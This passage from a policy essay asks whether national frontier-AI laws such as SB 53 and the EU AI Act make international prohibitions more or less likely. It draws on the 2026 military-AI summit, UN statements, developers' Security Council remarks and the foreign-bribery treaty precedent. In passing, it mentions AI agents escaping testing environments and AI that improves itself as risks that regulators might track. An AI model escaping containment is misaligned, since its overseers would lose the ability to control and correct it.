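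Military AI is a rough test of how much domestic laws matter as an excuse, because the frontier laws largely exclude governments' own military uses. Governments can hardly cite these laws when they refuse limits on weapons, yet they still refuse. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending, not including the United States or China, signed a non-binding list of 20 principles for military AI, according to InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because none wanted to limit itself while its rivals moved ahead.

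Fear of falling behind can therefore lead a government to refuse a prohibition even when it has no domestic law to use as an excuse. The excuse could still make a difference for civilian models, where the military stakes are lower and public criticism might matter more.

### How domestic laws could help negotiators

A treaty on red lines would need domestic laws to enforce it. The Global Call's organisers envisage an international agreement that each government turns into national law, national regulators that license and audit developers, and an international body that checks compliance. A country with a working AI regulator would already have part of that system, which other countries would have to create before they could comply with the treaty.

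Some of the lawmakers behind these domestic laws do not regard them as a substitute for a treaty. The Global Call's signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Neither could commit a government to a treaty, but their signatures make it harder to portray the two laws as ways to avoid one.

Negotiators could also borrow definitions, such as the three states' shared wording on catastrophic risk, but the states' definition of a critical safety incident would need revision. Türk said that AI that "escapes its testing environment" is too powerful, whereas California officials did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face.

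Domestic regulators can also collect evidence for negotiators, such as how often agents escape or which tests reveal dangerous abilities. But much of this evidence is confidential, so it will help only if governments agree to share it.

At Bridgetown, Guterres urged a global AI safety framework that starts from national rules. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he wanted to strengthen those rules without assuming that one model would suit every country, and to make their tests and terminology comparable. This should make the framework easier to join, especially for countries with few resources. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, cites UN figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six.

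Letting each government adapt common principles to its own system also limits what the framework can achieve, because no government has to prohibit a practice it currently allows. Guterres may have lowered his aims because national laws seemed adequate, making stronger international rules less urgent. But he is at least as likely to have done so because he expected Washington to reject anything stronger. He has not given up on prohibitions in general, since at the same summit he repeated his call to ban autonomous weapons.

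In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles in return for access to markets, which would use domestic law as leverage. Aguirre goes further, urging every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements and to halt the development of AI that improves itself. If several countries with large markets passed such laws, they would share a prohibition before any treaty existed and would have a reason to negotiate one that covered the remaining countries.

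### Would companies want their rivals bound?

Companies that must obey a domestic law have sometimes pressed for a treaty so that foreign competitors face the same rule. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained of losing contracts to rivals from countries without such a law. In 1988 Congress relaxed parts of the ban but told the president to seek an international agreement. In 1997 more than 30 countries signed a binding convention against foreign bribery.

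This precedent supports the view that domestic laws lead to treaties, although it took 20 years. It also shows that companies can ask for a weaker law at home as well as a stricter one abroad. American companies cared because the ban was costing them business, whereas the present frontier AI laws cost developers little and so give them little reason to demand that Chinese companies face the same duties.

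OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements to the Security Council on 23 September fit this pattern. According to Aguirre, their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined the head of Hugging Face in calling for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The companies were already subject to SB 53 and the AI Act but still asked for more at the international level.

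But these requests concern testing and reporting, which the domestic laws also cover, and Aguirre's short summary mentions no request for a prohibition. OpenAI and Anthropic did not endorse the Global Call as organisations, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed it. The Chinese developer Z.ai endorsed it.

Developers covered by the same laws also disagree about what further limits are needed, so their views evidently depend on more than the rules they already follow. Mediafax reports that Altman and Amodei called for slower development in September, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to keep moving quickly.

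### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Australia could provide a test, because its prime minister signed the leaders' call before the country had a frontier AI law. Suppose other countries propose a ban on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. If Australia supports the ban before its law passes, then opposes it afterward because it says the law is enough, the claim that domestic laws give governments a reason to avoid international prohibitions would look much stronger. If Australia instead offers its new definitions and inspectors to the negotiators, the law would have helped the negotiations. One country might change its mind for other reasons, such as an election or American pressure, so researchers would need to compare several countries.

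A vote in the UN General Assembly would supply more cases at once. Governments often explain their votes there, and researchers could count how many opponents cited a domestic law. They should also check whether each of these governments opposed similar proposals before it passed the law. If so, the law might be a convenient argument for its opposition rather than the cause.

The proposals would have to differ in how much they demanded of governments, because domestic laws might give governments a reason to avoid some prohibitions but not others. For example, governments with AI laws might readily accept a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons but cite those laws to reject a halt to risky training. In that case, both views would be partly right.

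Officials may never mention that a domestic law has made a treaty seem less urgent to them, so detecting this effect requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers could tell half of a large group of voters that their country has a frontier AI law, then ask everyone whether they support an international ban. If support were 60% among those told about the law and 70% among the rest, the law would have reduced the pressure on the government. The researchers could then tell a third group that the law requires companies to manage risks but does not prohibit dangerous models. If support in that group were also 70%, campaigners for a treaty could recover the lost pressure by explaining what the law does.
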